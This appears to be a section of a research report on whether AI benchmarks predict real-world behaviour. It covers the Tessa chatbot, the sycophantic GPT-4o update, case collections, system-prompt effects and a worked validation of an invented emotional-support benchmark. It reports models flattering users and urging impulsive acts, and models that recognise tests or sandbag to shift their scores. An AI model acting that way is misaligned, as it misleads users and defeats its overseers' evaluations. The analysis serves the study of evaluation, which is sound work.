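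## Observation of deployed systems

The volunteers in these trials worked on assigned tasks or knew that researchers would read their conversations. Reports on deployed systems cover people who brought their own problems, and papers on the evaluation-deployment gap often begin with an example of a system that failed such people.

### The Tessa chatbot

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues open with Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, withdrew in May 2023 after it gave advice about weight loss and daily calorie deficits to people who came for support. They treat this as a sign that socio-cognitive benchmarks do not predict behaviour in real settings. Tessa would be an example of this only if it had scored well on such a benchmark.

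Researchers had studied a different version of Tessa. According to Gizmodo, the academics Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and C. Barr Taylor guided its creation in 2018 with a grant from NEDA, and a company now called Cass developed it. Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR, in a report carried by WYSU (2023), that the version her team tested could only choose from a limited number of prewritten replies. The team had decided that AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. Shortly before the failure, Fortune (2023) quoted her as saying that Tessa was not an open-ended tool that would offer "a listening ear", so its designers did not claim that it had empathy.

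The main evidence for Tessa was a trial with people. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* cites a 2021 paper that followed more than 700 volunteers and found that the program seemed to reduce the onset of eating disorders, at least in the short term. The article describes the volunteers as having eating disorders, but a study of onset needs people who do not yet have one. The trial therefore probably tested prevention, which is a different task from answering questions from people who are already ill.

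Cass later added a generative AI feature that let Tessa write new replies. Michigan Public (2023) reports that NEDA's chief executive said Cass did this without the charity's knowledge or approval, while the head of Cass told NPR that the change was part of their contract. In a statement to Cheddar, NEDA said that the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". Either way, the 2021 trial gave no evidence about the system that failed.

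Nobody appears to have reported a socio-cognitive benchmark score for either version, and Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues mention none. The case therefore can't show that a good score failed to predict bad behaviour. The generative version might have failed an empathy benchmark badly, in which case running one would have protected people. The case does show that evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next, even when the name on the website stays the same.

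### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is better evidence, because OpenAI had tested the same system that went wrong. It released the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version.

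Before the release, OpenAI tested the update with sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update.

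None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the release process. The episode therefore shows that a set of tests can leave out a construct, just as a single test can leave out part of one. It doesn't show that a sycophancy benchmark gave a wrong result. OpenAI does not report how the update would have scored on laboratory sycophancy tasks, so nobody can tell from its account whether those tasks would have detected the problem.

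The failure of the user trial is more surprising, since critics of benchmarks usually ask for this kind of realism. The trial measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. The update had also introduced a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were among the trial's measures. Training had thus pushed the model to do well on one of these measures, which made a good result less informative. OpenAI thinks that several changes, including this reward, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial separately.

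Users can also misjudge more concrete benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which software developers believed that AI made them more productive, although it slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex tasks. If programmers can misjudge how long their own work takes, a user's thumbs-up is a poor measure of whether marriage advice was good.

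OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over problems of personality or reliability, even if users liked the new version. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some versions early. A shorter post from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help where people tire of flattery or later regret the advice, but it will not help when a user quarrels with her family on a chatbot's encouragement and remains grateful for it.

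Neither post reports how often the updated model or the earlier version was sycophantic. The company could have estimated this by having people rate equal samples of conversations from before, during and after the update, without telling them which version had replied. Running a sycophancy benchmark on both versions as well would have shown whether the scores changed with the behaviour. Emotional reliance is harder to measure from logs, because no single reply shows that a user has stopped calling her friends. Researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and ask them about their lives outside the chat.

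### Collections of cases

Two episodes are too few to show how common such failures are. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) discusses 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law. It argues that these cases show a systematic gap between benchmark results and usefulness, and identifies three recurring failures.

In proxy displacement, people measure something convenient and treat it as the thing they care about. An American healthcare algorithm used predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need, and at the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. In temporal collapse, people mistake a short-term result for a lasting one. Users of mental health chatbots such as Woebot had fewer symptoms after two or three weeks, but reviews found only weak and mixed evidence of benefit at longer follow-up. In distributional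 concealment, a good average hides a group that does badly, as when teaching software raises average marks but does less for the weakest pupils.

All three could affect an empathy benchmark. Raters may reward sympathetic wording instead of help, a comforting reply may make things worse by next month, and a model that does well on average may misread teenagers. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose to measure what a system does to people instead:

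utility = what a person can do after using the system − what she could do before

Studies of deployed systems would measure several abilities separately, for each group of users and over different periods. For example, someone who used a chatbot to prepare for difficult conversations with her sister might handle them better with its help but worse on her own three months later. A single score for the chatbot's replies would not show either change.

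The cases are weak evidence that the gap is systematic. The paper does not describe a search for cases or a rule for including them, and it defines its cases as systems that scored well and then failed. Cases chosen this way would look the same whether benchmarks misled people 5 or 95 per cent of the time. The paper also gives the number of cases as 28 in the abstract, 25 in the main text and 24 in the title of the table that lists them.

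Several entries also don't fit the claim. The healthcare algorithm, an essay-marking program and the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending are not generative AI. The entry on AI-written summaries describes no deployed system, and its claim that summaries "plausibly" harm learning is based on research on memory. The main text says that a tool for predicting sepsis missed 67 per cent of cases, but the table says that outside researchers found its performance high or reasonable.

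Only the entry on mental health chatbots comes close to socio-cognitive benchmarks, but its "benchmark" consists of measures of engagement, satisfaction and short-term symptoms, which are already outcomes for users. The collection contains no system that did well on a test of empathy, theory of mind, moral reasoning or personality and then treated its users badly.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar general claim with more authority, since more than 100 experts contributed to their report, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be. They give three reasons: many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, good results do not guarantee good behaviour in real use, and no tester can foresee everything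 users will do.

The report reviews other people's studies, and its support for the second reason is weaker than its wording suggests. As a sign that some harms surface only in deployment, it cites the experiment on training models to sound warm, which involved no deployment. It also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies. This shows that a high score does not guarantee safety. To tell whether scores predict safety, one would also need to know whether lower-scoring models gave more unsafe replies.

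### One model behind two system prompts

There is also an argument that a gap should exist even when a benchmark measures its construct perfectly. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the trained model, S is the software around it, such as the system prompt, memory and search tools, and C is the context, including who the users are and who supervises the system. A benchmark normally holds S and C fixed. Its score therefore describes behaviour under one combination, and two deployments of the same model can behave quite differently.

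In one example, someone who takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. GPT-4o advises caution immediately with its default prompt, but when prompted to clarify first, it asks about the dose, kidney disease and recent blood tests before answering.

An invented example shows how this could change what a social score means. Suppose a test contains messages in which the user states a mistaken belief about a medicine, and a model with no system prompt corrects it 90 per cent of the time. A companion app tells the model to be supportive and avoid contradicting people. A pharmacy tells it to look for misunderstandings before replying. Teenagers state their mistaken belief outright 30 per cent of the time and otherwise only hint at it, while nurses state it outright 80 per cent of the time.

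| System prompt | Corrects a stated belief | Corrects a hinted belief | Corrects teenagers | Corrects nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 40% | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| Pharmacy | 90% | 60% | 69% | 84% |

The 19 per cent figure for teenagers using the companion app is (0.3 × 40) + (0.7 × 10), and the other figures are calculated the same way. The test score of 90 per cent is correct and is the same for all four combinations.

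Differences like these matter to a buyer if system prompts change some models more than others, because the model with the best test score may then not be the best choice. Suppose a rival model scores only 80 per cent on the test, but its prompt overrides the facts less often. In the companion app it corrects 60 per cent of stated beliefs and 30 per cent of hinted ones. Overall, it would correct 39 per cent of teenagers' mistakes, twice as many as the model with the higher test score.

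The same system prompt can affect models differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models with four system prompts on 15 questions about medicine, law and technology, producing 180 transcripts. Two raters, who did not know which prompt the model had received, scored how well each reply helped the user check the answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. One prompt told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to verify what it said. With this prompt, the score of Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Llama-4-Scout scored highest with the plain prompt.

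The experiment is small, with about a dozen main transcripts for each combination of model and prompt, and no users took part. The prompt also asked for what the raters scored, so Claude's improvement mostly shows that it follows instructions. The difference between the models still matters, because it means that no fixed correction can turn a score under one prompt into a prediction for another.

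Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that evidence from a simpler level of testing gives an upper bound on how well a deployed system will behave. Their own results contradict this, since Claude did far better with the added prompt than as a plain chatbot, the setting they treat as the baseline for ordinary tests. Deployment can make a model behave better than its benchmark score suggests, as well as worse. OpenAI relied on this when it changed the system prompt on the Sunday night, which it says was meant to mitigate much of the harm before the old model returned, though it gives no measurements.

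This argument concerns only extrapolation from the test to actual use, so the original benchmark can still be a valid measure of the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend claims of the form "this model, with this software, for these users, scored X", which is close to what Kane asks for. A company can follow part of this advice with little extra work by running existing benchmarks with its own system prompt.

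### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish tests from real use. They also describe experiments in which models did worse during evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern called sandbagging. They do not say how often either happens, and they caution that behaviour in such experiments may not carry over to ordinary use.

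People usually know when they are taking a test too, and may answer so as to please an employer. But in most examinations everyone knows it, so this knowledge explains little of the difference between candidates. Models may differ in how many items they recognise, and one model may recognise some benchmarks but not others. The effect on a score can be written as

score = a × t + (1 − a) × u

where a is the share of items that the model recognises as a test, t is how often it behaves well on those items, and u is how often it behaves well on the rest. If unrecognised items resemble real use, u is the figure that matters to users.

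Suppose a model passes 95 per cent of the items it recognises as tests and 60 per cent of the rest. If it recognises a fifth of the items, it scores 67 per cent. If the next version recognises four fifths and is otherwise identical, it scores 88 per cent. A developer would report a gain of 21 points in, say, resisting sycophancy, but users would notice no difference. The gain reflects construct-irrelevant variance, which could grow as models get better at recognising tests from context.

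Recognising a test distorts a model's score only if it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often a model can identify a test and whether it then acts differently. A model that correctly answers "Is this a test?" may never make that judgement unprompted.

A model that recognises a test can inflate its score more easily on tests of tendencies than on tests of ability. Recognising a difficult false-belief test doesn't enable a model to solve it, although the model could hide an ability by deliberately answering wrongly. In a test of sycophancy or moral conduct, the model can often identify the reply an examiner would prefer and only has to give it. A good score on an obvious test of conduct is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. A bad score is more informative, because a model that flatters people even when it recognises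 a test will probably flatter them in ordinary use as well.

### Tests built from real conversations

Building tests from real user conversations can make them less recognisable and closer to what people ask. WildBench (2024) draws on more than a million logs of people talking to chatbots. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that it still scores a single reply against a checklist, even when it shows the model several earlier turns. It therefore tests how a model answers realistic messages without testing how the model handles a conversation.

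In Chatbot Arena, people talk to two models and choose the reply they prefer. Arena-Hard is a fixed test built from filtered Chatbot Arena prompts. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two coders check each benchmark for eight features of interaction, such as keeping track of earlier turns and correcting misunderstandings. Chatbot Arena received partial credit for four features and Arena-Hard for one, although their prompts come from the same source.

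Rifts, from 2025, is more relevant to theory of mind. It also scores only the next turn, but it tests whether the model asks for clarification or follows up when the conversation requires it. This is closer to a test of functional theory of mind than most false-belief tests are, because the model has to act on what the user has left unsaid. The coders examined 16 benchmarks in all and found none that scored whether a reply helps the user check its content. None of the 16 is presented as a measure of empathy, personality or theory of mind, so the audit does not show how tests of those constructs would fare.

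Recorded conversations contain users' replies only to the model that was deployed, and better scoring can't reveal how users would have replied to a different one. Suppose a woman told a chatbot that her sister had not called for a month, and it advised her to demand an explanation. Her next message says that she did so and that her sister is now furious. A better model might have first asked whether the sister knew that she was upset, in which case the woman would not have sent that second message. Researchers can use the log to test how a new model responds to the quarrel, but not whether it would have prevented the quarrel. To test that, they need live users or well-tested simulated ones.

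Logs also overrepresent people who found a chatbot worth talking to. Someone who gave up after one clumsy reply contributes a single message, while a satisfied user may contribute hundreds. A benchmark that samples messages at random will therefore contain few messages from the people earlier models served worst.

### What reports from the field leave out

Failures are more likely than successes to become public. A person whom a chatbot talked out of a bad decision seldom becomes a case study. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, a failure that affected one user in a million each week would have affected 500 people, enough for a steady supply of alarming stories about a very rare problem. A common problem that most people never reported could produce the same stories.

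A count of failures would still need a comparison. NEDA was winding down a human-staffed helpline when it turned to Tessa. To judge the chatbot's effect, one would want to know what happened to similar callers who reached a volunteer and to those who reached nobody. Mondal and Bhardwaj note a related problem in hospitals, where monitoring may show that an AI tool has failed but not whether the model, the clinician's use of it or the local routine caused the failure.

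Companies hold most of the records that could settle such questions, and they have good reasons not to publish conversations about suicide or divorce, so outsiders mostly depend on what a company chooses to report. OpenAI's account of its mistake is detailed and unflattering, but no outsider can check what "generally looked good" meant or compare the update with earlier ones that caused no complaints. Companies also routinely collect measures that suit their own purposes. Vishwarupe and colleagues object that clicks and retention show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check what it tells them.

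Companies that test an update on a random group of users already have much of what a better study needs, because the users who keep the old version are a comparison group. Raters who don't know which version produced each conversation could measure how often each version is sycophantic, and the company could publish those rates without the conversations. After a dozen updates, it could check whether changes in a benchmark score had predicted changes in the model's sycophancy toward users.

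## Statistical checks, and a worked validation of one benchmark

If a company finds that benchmark scores agree with measures of behaviour, it still has to work out why. The benchmark may measure the right ability, both measures may use the same format, or large models may do well at almost everything. Statistical methods can help distinguish these explanations if the company measures each ability in more than one way.

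### Separating the construct from the format

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several constructs by several methods and correlating every measure with every other. The resulting table is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose a researcher tests forty models for empathy and theory of mind, measuring each trait with a multiple-choice test and with ratings of conversations. Raters give separate scores for empathy (how well the model responds to the user's feelings) and theory of mind (whether it notices what the user doesn't know). The four measures give six pairwise correlations. The table shows two invented sets of results.

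| Measures compared | If the tests are valid | If format drives the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy by multiple choice and in conversation | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Theory of mind by multiple choice and in conversation | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Empathy and theory of mind, both by multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Empathy and theory of mind, both in conversation | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Empathy by multiple choice, theory of mind in conversation | 0.25 | 0.10 |
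| Theory of mind by multiple choice, empathy in conversation | 0.20 | 0.15 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper that uses Campbell and Fiske's method, gives their rules. One is that two measures of the same construct should agree more than measures of different constructs do, even when the latter share a format. The middle column meets this rule. In the last column, a model's multiple-choice empathy score predicts its multiple-choice theory-of-mind score well but its empathy in conversation poorly. A researcher with only the two multiple-choice tests would see the correlation of 0.75 and might conclude that empathy and theory of mind are closely related in language models.

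Serapio-García and colleagues built such a matrix for personality, but both of their methods were questionnaires, so the high correlations they found could reflect a habit of answering all questionnaires in a similar way. Contreras also built one from two questionnaires, his own and a Big Five inventory. He also had people rate model replies, which comes closer to a second method, and these ratings hardly correlated with the self-reports.

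In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the same logic to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, dropped eight benchmarks that ranked models poorly or unreliably, and correlated the rankings from the other 48. None of these benchmarks measures theory of mind, empathy or personality, but a few concern ethics.

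Language models' rankings on the ethics benchmarks agreed more with their rankings on capability tests, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, than with one another. For ETHICS and MoralChoice, the team also tested whether two ability scores per model, one for ethics and one for the capability test, predicted its answers to individual items better than a single score for both. The improvement was tiny, and no larger than for a pair of capability tests. A good score on these ethics tests may therefore mostly reflect general capability. But the correlations can't rule out that more capable models are also better at moral judgement.

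BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how such overlap can arise. In one item, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and it must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings based on BBQ accuracy are in fact more similar to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

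Format also mattered. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between tests judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. The effects of format and concept are hard to separate in this second result, because nearly all the refusal tests use a language-model judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests does. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did, which suggests an effect of format but is only one case.

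### Why statistical models keep finding size

All six correlations in a matrix may also be high. The tests then share something, and researchers need to know what it is. A latent factor model explains many scores by a few unobserved abilities:

score on a test = (loading 1 × ability 1) + (loading 2 × ability 2) + … + error

A loading is how strongly the score depends on an ability. The error covers whatever is specific to that test, such as oddly phrased instructions.

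Computer scientists more often start from scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size or the computation used to train it. "Observational" scaling laws adapt this idea by using principal component analysis to compress scores on several benchmarks into a few numbers, which then predict performance on other tasks. The compression has no error term, so it treats the quirks of particular tests as part of a model's ability.

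Both methods look for whatever makes scores rise and fall together, and in language models that is largely scale. A model with 70 billion parameters usually beats one with a billion on arithmetic, on trivia and on spotting sarcasm. The largest factor therefore tends to follow size, whatever names the tests have. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews three earlier studies with this pattern:

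- Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models. The one that explained most correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.
- Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor behind 66 per cent of the variance. They called it "Artificial General Ability".
- Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 77 models. The first component explained about 80 per cent of the variance.

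Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes size explicitly:

ability = (weight × log of the number of parameters) + a part that size does not explain

Scores then depend on these abilities plus error, as in an ordinary factor model. He fitted it to results for 4,395 open language models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles. In some versions of the analysis, he also transformed the scores to follow the S-shaped curve along which accuracy usually rises with model size.

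An ordinary factor model of the untransformed scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. This difference seems to be due to the transformation of the scores, because the ordinary factor model gave almost the same three shares (41, 37 and 14 per cent) once the scores were transformed, with no information about size. Kearns instead takes the difference as evidence that the dominant factor was an illusion created by leaving size out.

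Which model fits better also depends on the measure. On the transformed scores, the ordinary model reproduced the correlations slightly better (a comparative fit index of 0.984 against 0.978, where 1 is perfect), but the structured model did better on two criteria that weigh the likelihood of the data against the number of parameters.

Kearns then tested prediction by leaving out each task in turn. He used the weakest 80 per cent of models on that task to learn how scores depended on the estimated abilities, then used this relationship to predict the scores of the strongest 20 per cent.

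| Method | Average squared error on the held-out scores |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |

The structured model beat the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of the model's advantage came from a single task, Temporal sequences. More importantly for this report, size alone explained only 12 to 52 per cent of the variance in scores on single tasks, and even the dominant factor shared less than half its variance with size. "General capability" is therefore a better name than "size" for what the tests have in common, which presumably also depends on the quality of the training data and on post-training.

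The thesis barely covers social abilities. The closest task, Snarks, tests sarcasm detection with 178 two-option questions. Nobody appears to have fitted these statistical models to a large set of theory-of-mind or empathy scores. Until somebody does, a study that finds a correlation between two social scores should at least report how much of it remains after adjusting for general capability.

### Predicting success on a new item

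Factors also depend on which models and tests went into the analysis. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* makes this objection and prefers ADeLe, a method that rates the items themselves. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating an item's demands, from 0 (none) to 5 and above. A language model applies them to each item. A Sally story might demand level 4 of "mind modelling and social cognition" and level 0 of quantitative reasoning.

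The team rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks and ran 15 language models on them. They used the results to estimate the level each model can handle on each scale. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new item requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the item requires level 4 on the second scale and the model can handle only level 2.

To make predictions, the researchers trained a program on the ratings and each model's past successes and failures. It predicted results on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks better than programs that worked from the text of the items, including a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also found higher levels on the social scale in models that reason in writing before answering.

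The scales may help with disputes about what models can do. Contradictory claims about reasoning arose because different tests required different levels of the same abilities, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which reports that the study was published in *Nature* in April 2026. This could also explain part of the dispute over Kosinski's stories, if a transparent container raises an item's social demand. Rating the original and altered stories on the scales would be an easy way to check.

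Two of the scales rate how unusual an item is and how much material it contains, both of which can make it harder or easier for reasons unrelated to ability. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. Together, the three ratings address part of the construct-irrelevant variance in a score. But ADeLe predicts whether a model will answer an item correctly, and many replies to a grieving person can't be marked against an answer key. ADeLe also needs a description of the task. Someone rating the message about the slides on the desktop has to know that a colleague moved the slides, or the message will seem to demand nothing of the model.

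### Whether rankings hold when scores do not

Some researchers, including Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, defend them on the more modest ground that they can rank models correctly even if their scores mean little by themselves. Suppose three assistants score 85, 75 and 65 on a test and succeed with 60, 50 and 40 per cent of users. Each score is 25 points higher than the assistant's success rate, but a buyer who picks the top scorer still gets the best of the three.

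The ranking can still change if a fault, such as memorised items, affects some models more than others. A ranking is also not enough for a buyer who needs to know whether even the best model is safe to use.

Desai and colleagues provide a small test of stability. Three of their models and 14 of their benchmarks also appear in HELM, an older collection of results that used different prompts. Scores sometimes differed widely. On one benchmark, a small Llama 2 model scored 17.6 per cent in their test and 85.1 per cent in HELM, partly because HELM had used a version without chat training. Rankings were more stable on ten of the benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the average was 0.25 on the other four, where many models failed to give answers in the required form.

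The team excluded those four because their rankings disagreed with HELM's, so 0.74 overstates the stability. The average over all 14 is about 0.60. Three models can also be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match HELM's one time in six. The comparison uses the same items under different prompts, so it can't show whether a test ranks models as users would.

Nobody appears to have shown that social tests rank models in the same order as their behaviour with real users would. In Contreras's study, self-reports did not rank models as human raters did. GPT-4o stayed ahead of Llama with users in the ChatBench experiment, but two models can keep their order by luck. To support the claim for an empathy test, researchers would have to rank perhaps twenty or more models both by their test scores and by how they treat real users.

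### Validating an emotional-support benchmark

SupportChoice is a benchmark invented here to illustrate a validation study. It has 200 short messages from people with personal troubles, each with four possible replies, and the model has to pick the reply that a panel of counsellors preferred. A charity that runs an online chat for lonely and grieving adults is considering using the scores to choose a model.

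The charity's decision depends on whether, among the models it could afford, those with higher SupportChoice scores will give better emotional support to adults who use its chat when the models run under its own system prompt. The validation tests this narrower claim because "SupportChoice measures empathy" is too vague to test.

**List the assumptions.** Each step from the score to the claim needs support, as in Kane's approach.

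| Assumption | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| The preferred replies really are better | A second panel chooses without seeing the key |
| The messages resemble those that users send | Compare them with a sample from users who agreed to share theirs |
| A model that picks a good reply can also write one | Have models write replies, and have counsellors rate them |
| Good single replies lead to good conversations | Rate whole conversations |
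| The score reflects more than general capability | Compare it with scores on unrelated tests |
| Conversations that counsellors rate highly help people | Ask users how they are some weeks later |

If a check near the top of the table fails, the charity can avoid paying for the later ones. For instance, if the second panel often disagrees with the key, the charity should have the items rewritten before it recruits anyone.

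**Choosing a criterion.** The charity uses counsellors' ratings of real conversations as its criterion. It rules out simulated users because they can be too forthcoming, and thumbs-up ratings because they reward flattery. Twenty models each hold 50 conversations with users who have agreed to take part. A computer assigns users to models at random, and a trained volunteer watches each conversation and can step in. Two counsellors then rate each transcript without knowing which model produced it.

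The average ratings have a reliability of 0.6, which puts the ceiling on any test's correlation with them at √0.6, or about 0.77.

The charity also decides in advance that it will use SupportChoice if the correlation is clearly above 0.3 and the score predicts the ratings better than general capability alone does. Without such a rule, almost any positive correlation could look good enough afterwards.

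**Collect the data.** The scores correlate with the ratings at r = 0.45. To find a 95 per cent confidence interval, a statistician converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.45 / 0.55) = 0.485

The margin of error is 1.96 / √(20 − 3) = 0.475, so z lies between 0.010 and 0.960. Converting back gives a correlation between about 0.01 and 0.74, so SupportChoice could be anywhere from almost useless to very useful for choosing a model.

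Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 20 models as independent. If five of them are versions of Llama, they share much of their training and count for fewer than five independent observations. Desai and colleagues therefore resampled whole families of models instead of individual models.

More conversations would help less than more models. Doubling them to 100 per model would raise the reliability of the ratings to

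(2 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75

and the expected correlation to about 0.50. The interval would still run from about 0.08 to 0.77, because its width depends mostly on the number of models.

**Check the rival explanation.** The charity averages each model's scores on tests of mathematics and science as a measure of general capability. This average correlates 0.8 with SupportChoice and 0.5 with the counsellors' ratings. The partial correlation estimates how closely SupportChoice and the ratings agree among models of equal capability:

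partial r = (0.45 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.05 / 0.52 ≈ 0.10

Once general capability is controlled for, almost no agreement remains between SupportChoice and the ratings. General capability alone accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and adding SupportChoice raises this to 25.7 per cent. On these figures, a public ranking of models by their performance in mathematics and science would guide the charity at least as well as a test that counsellors designed for the purpose.

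Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the drop, because correcting for their reliability of 0.6 raises the partial correlation only to about 0.14. But the uncorrected correlation has a wide confidence interval, from −0.37 to 0.53, so SupportChoice might still add something useful. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.10, a study would need nearly 800 models, far more than anyone could test with real users.

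The low figure has two possible explanations. SupportChoice may measure general capability and little else, for example because careful reading is enough to eliminate the three worse replies. Or it may measure skill at emotional support quite well, but that skill may hardly vary among models of equal capability. In the second case the test is valid but redundant. To tell which explanation is right, the charity could add models that are equally capable but differ in how they treat people, such as the original and warm versions that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. If these versions get similar scores on SupportChoice but very different ratings from counsellors, the test is a poor measure of support.

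The result meets neither of the charity's conditions, so the charity should not use SupportChoice to choose a model. The scores can still support the smaller claim that a model picks replies the counsellors prefer.

An organisation making a single purchase would do better to shortlist two models on capability, price and safety, and compare them directly. Given the reliability of the ratings, two models picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations of a single conversation's rating. Detecting a difference of that size 80 per cent of the time takes nearly 400 conversations with each model, or about 800 in all, which is fewer than the 1,000 in the validation study. Validation is worthwhile when many organisations will rely on the same benchmark, or when one organisation has to assess new models every few months.

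### What the published frameworks add

Several groups have proposed procedures for validating AI evaluations, and each would have changed a different part of this study.

Hanna Wallach and colleagues argued in 2025 that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those of the social sciences. They want evaluators to define a broad idea such as "emotional support" explicitly before anyone writes test items. The charity skipped this step. Its counsellors may have preferred some replies for their warmth and others for their practical advice, and a single score would hide the difference. The main drawback of writing a definition is the time it takes, including that of subject experts, who may disagree. A clear definition also doesn't show whether scores predict anything.

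Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, also in 2025, start from the claim somebody wants to make and ask what kinds of evidence it needs, which is close to the first two steps above. Under their approach, the charity would not have needed a trial with users if it only wanted to know whether models recognise a good reply. But somebody still has to run the study and decide how strong a correlation must be.

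*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides assumptions by the data needed to test them. Task assumptions concern whether the benchmark resembles conversations in actual use, and researchers can test them with conversation data alone. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards and whether it helps them, which researchers cannot test by changing the benchmark.

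Raman and colleagues illustrate the division with the medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, in which models alone named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time and people using them did so about 34 per cent of the time. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' own single messages lowered accuracy to 83 per cent, and allowing a full conversation lowered it to 64. Task assumptions therefore account for 31 points of the gap. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions, mainly that users would follow the model's answer. They obtain the 30 points by subtraction, so the figure includes anything they didn't measure, and they warn that the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

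They also propose a form called a BenchmarkCard, which records how a benchmark's conditions differ from those in actual use. The benchmark's designers state, for example, whether items are single messages and who makes the final decision, and each buyer records whether the same is true in its own setting. The Theory Trace Card instead records which parts of an ability a test covers. Filling in a BenchmarkCard takes little work, but it will omit any assumption that nobody thought of.

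Applying this framework to the charity reveals a weakness that the statistics can't. Counsellors' ratings are themselves a stand-in for whether users feel better. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers thought more highly of notes written with a language model's help, but became no better at testing the patients who needed it. If ratings of emotional support mislead in the same way, a correlation of 0.9 with them would not justify using SupportChoice. To find out, the charity would have to randomly assign users to different models and ask them weeks later how they were sleeping and whether they had talked to anyone they knew. This trial would be the slowest and most expensive of these checks, and some users would not reply.
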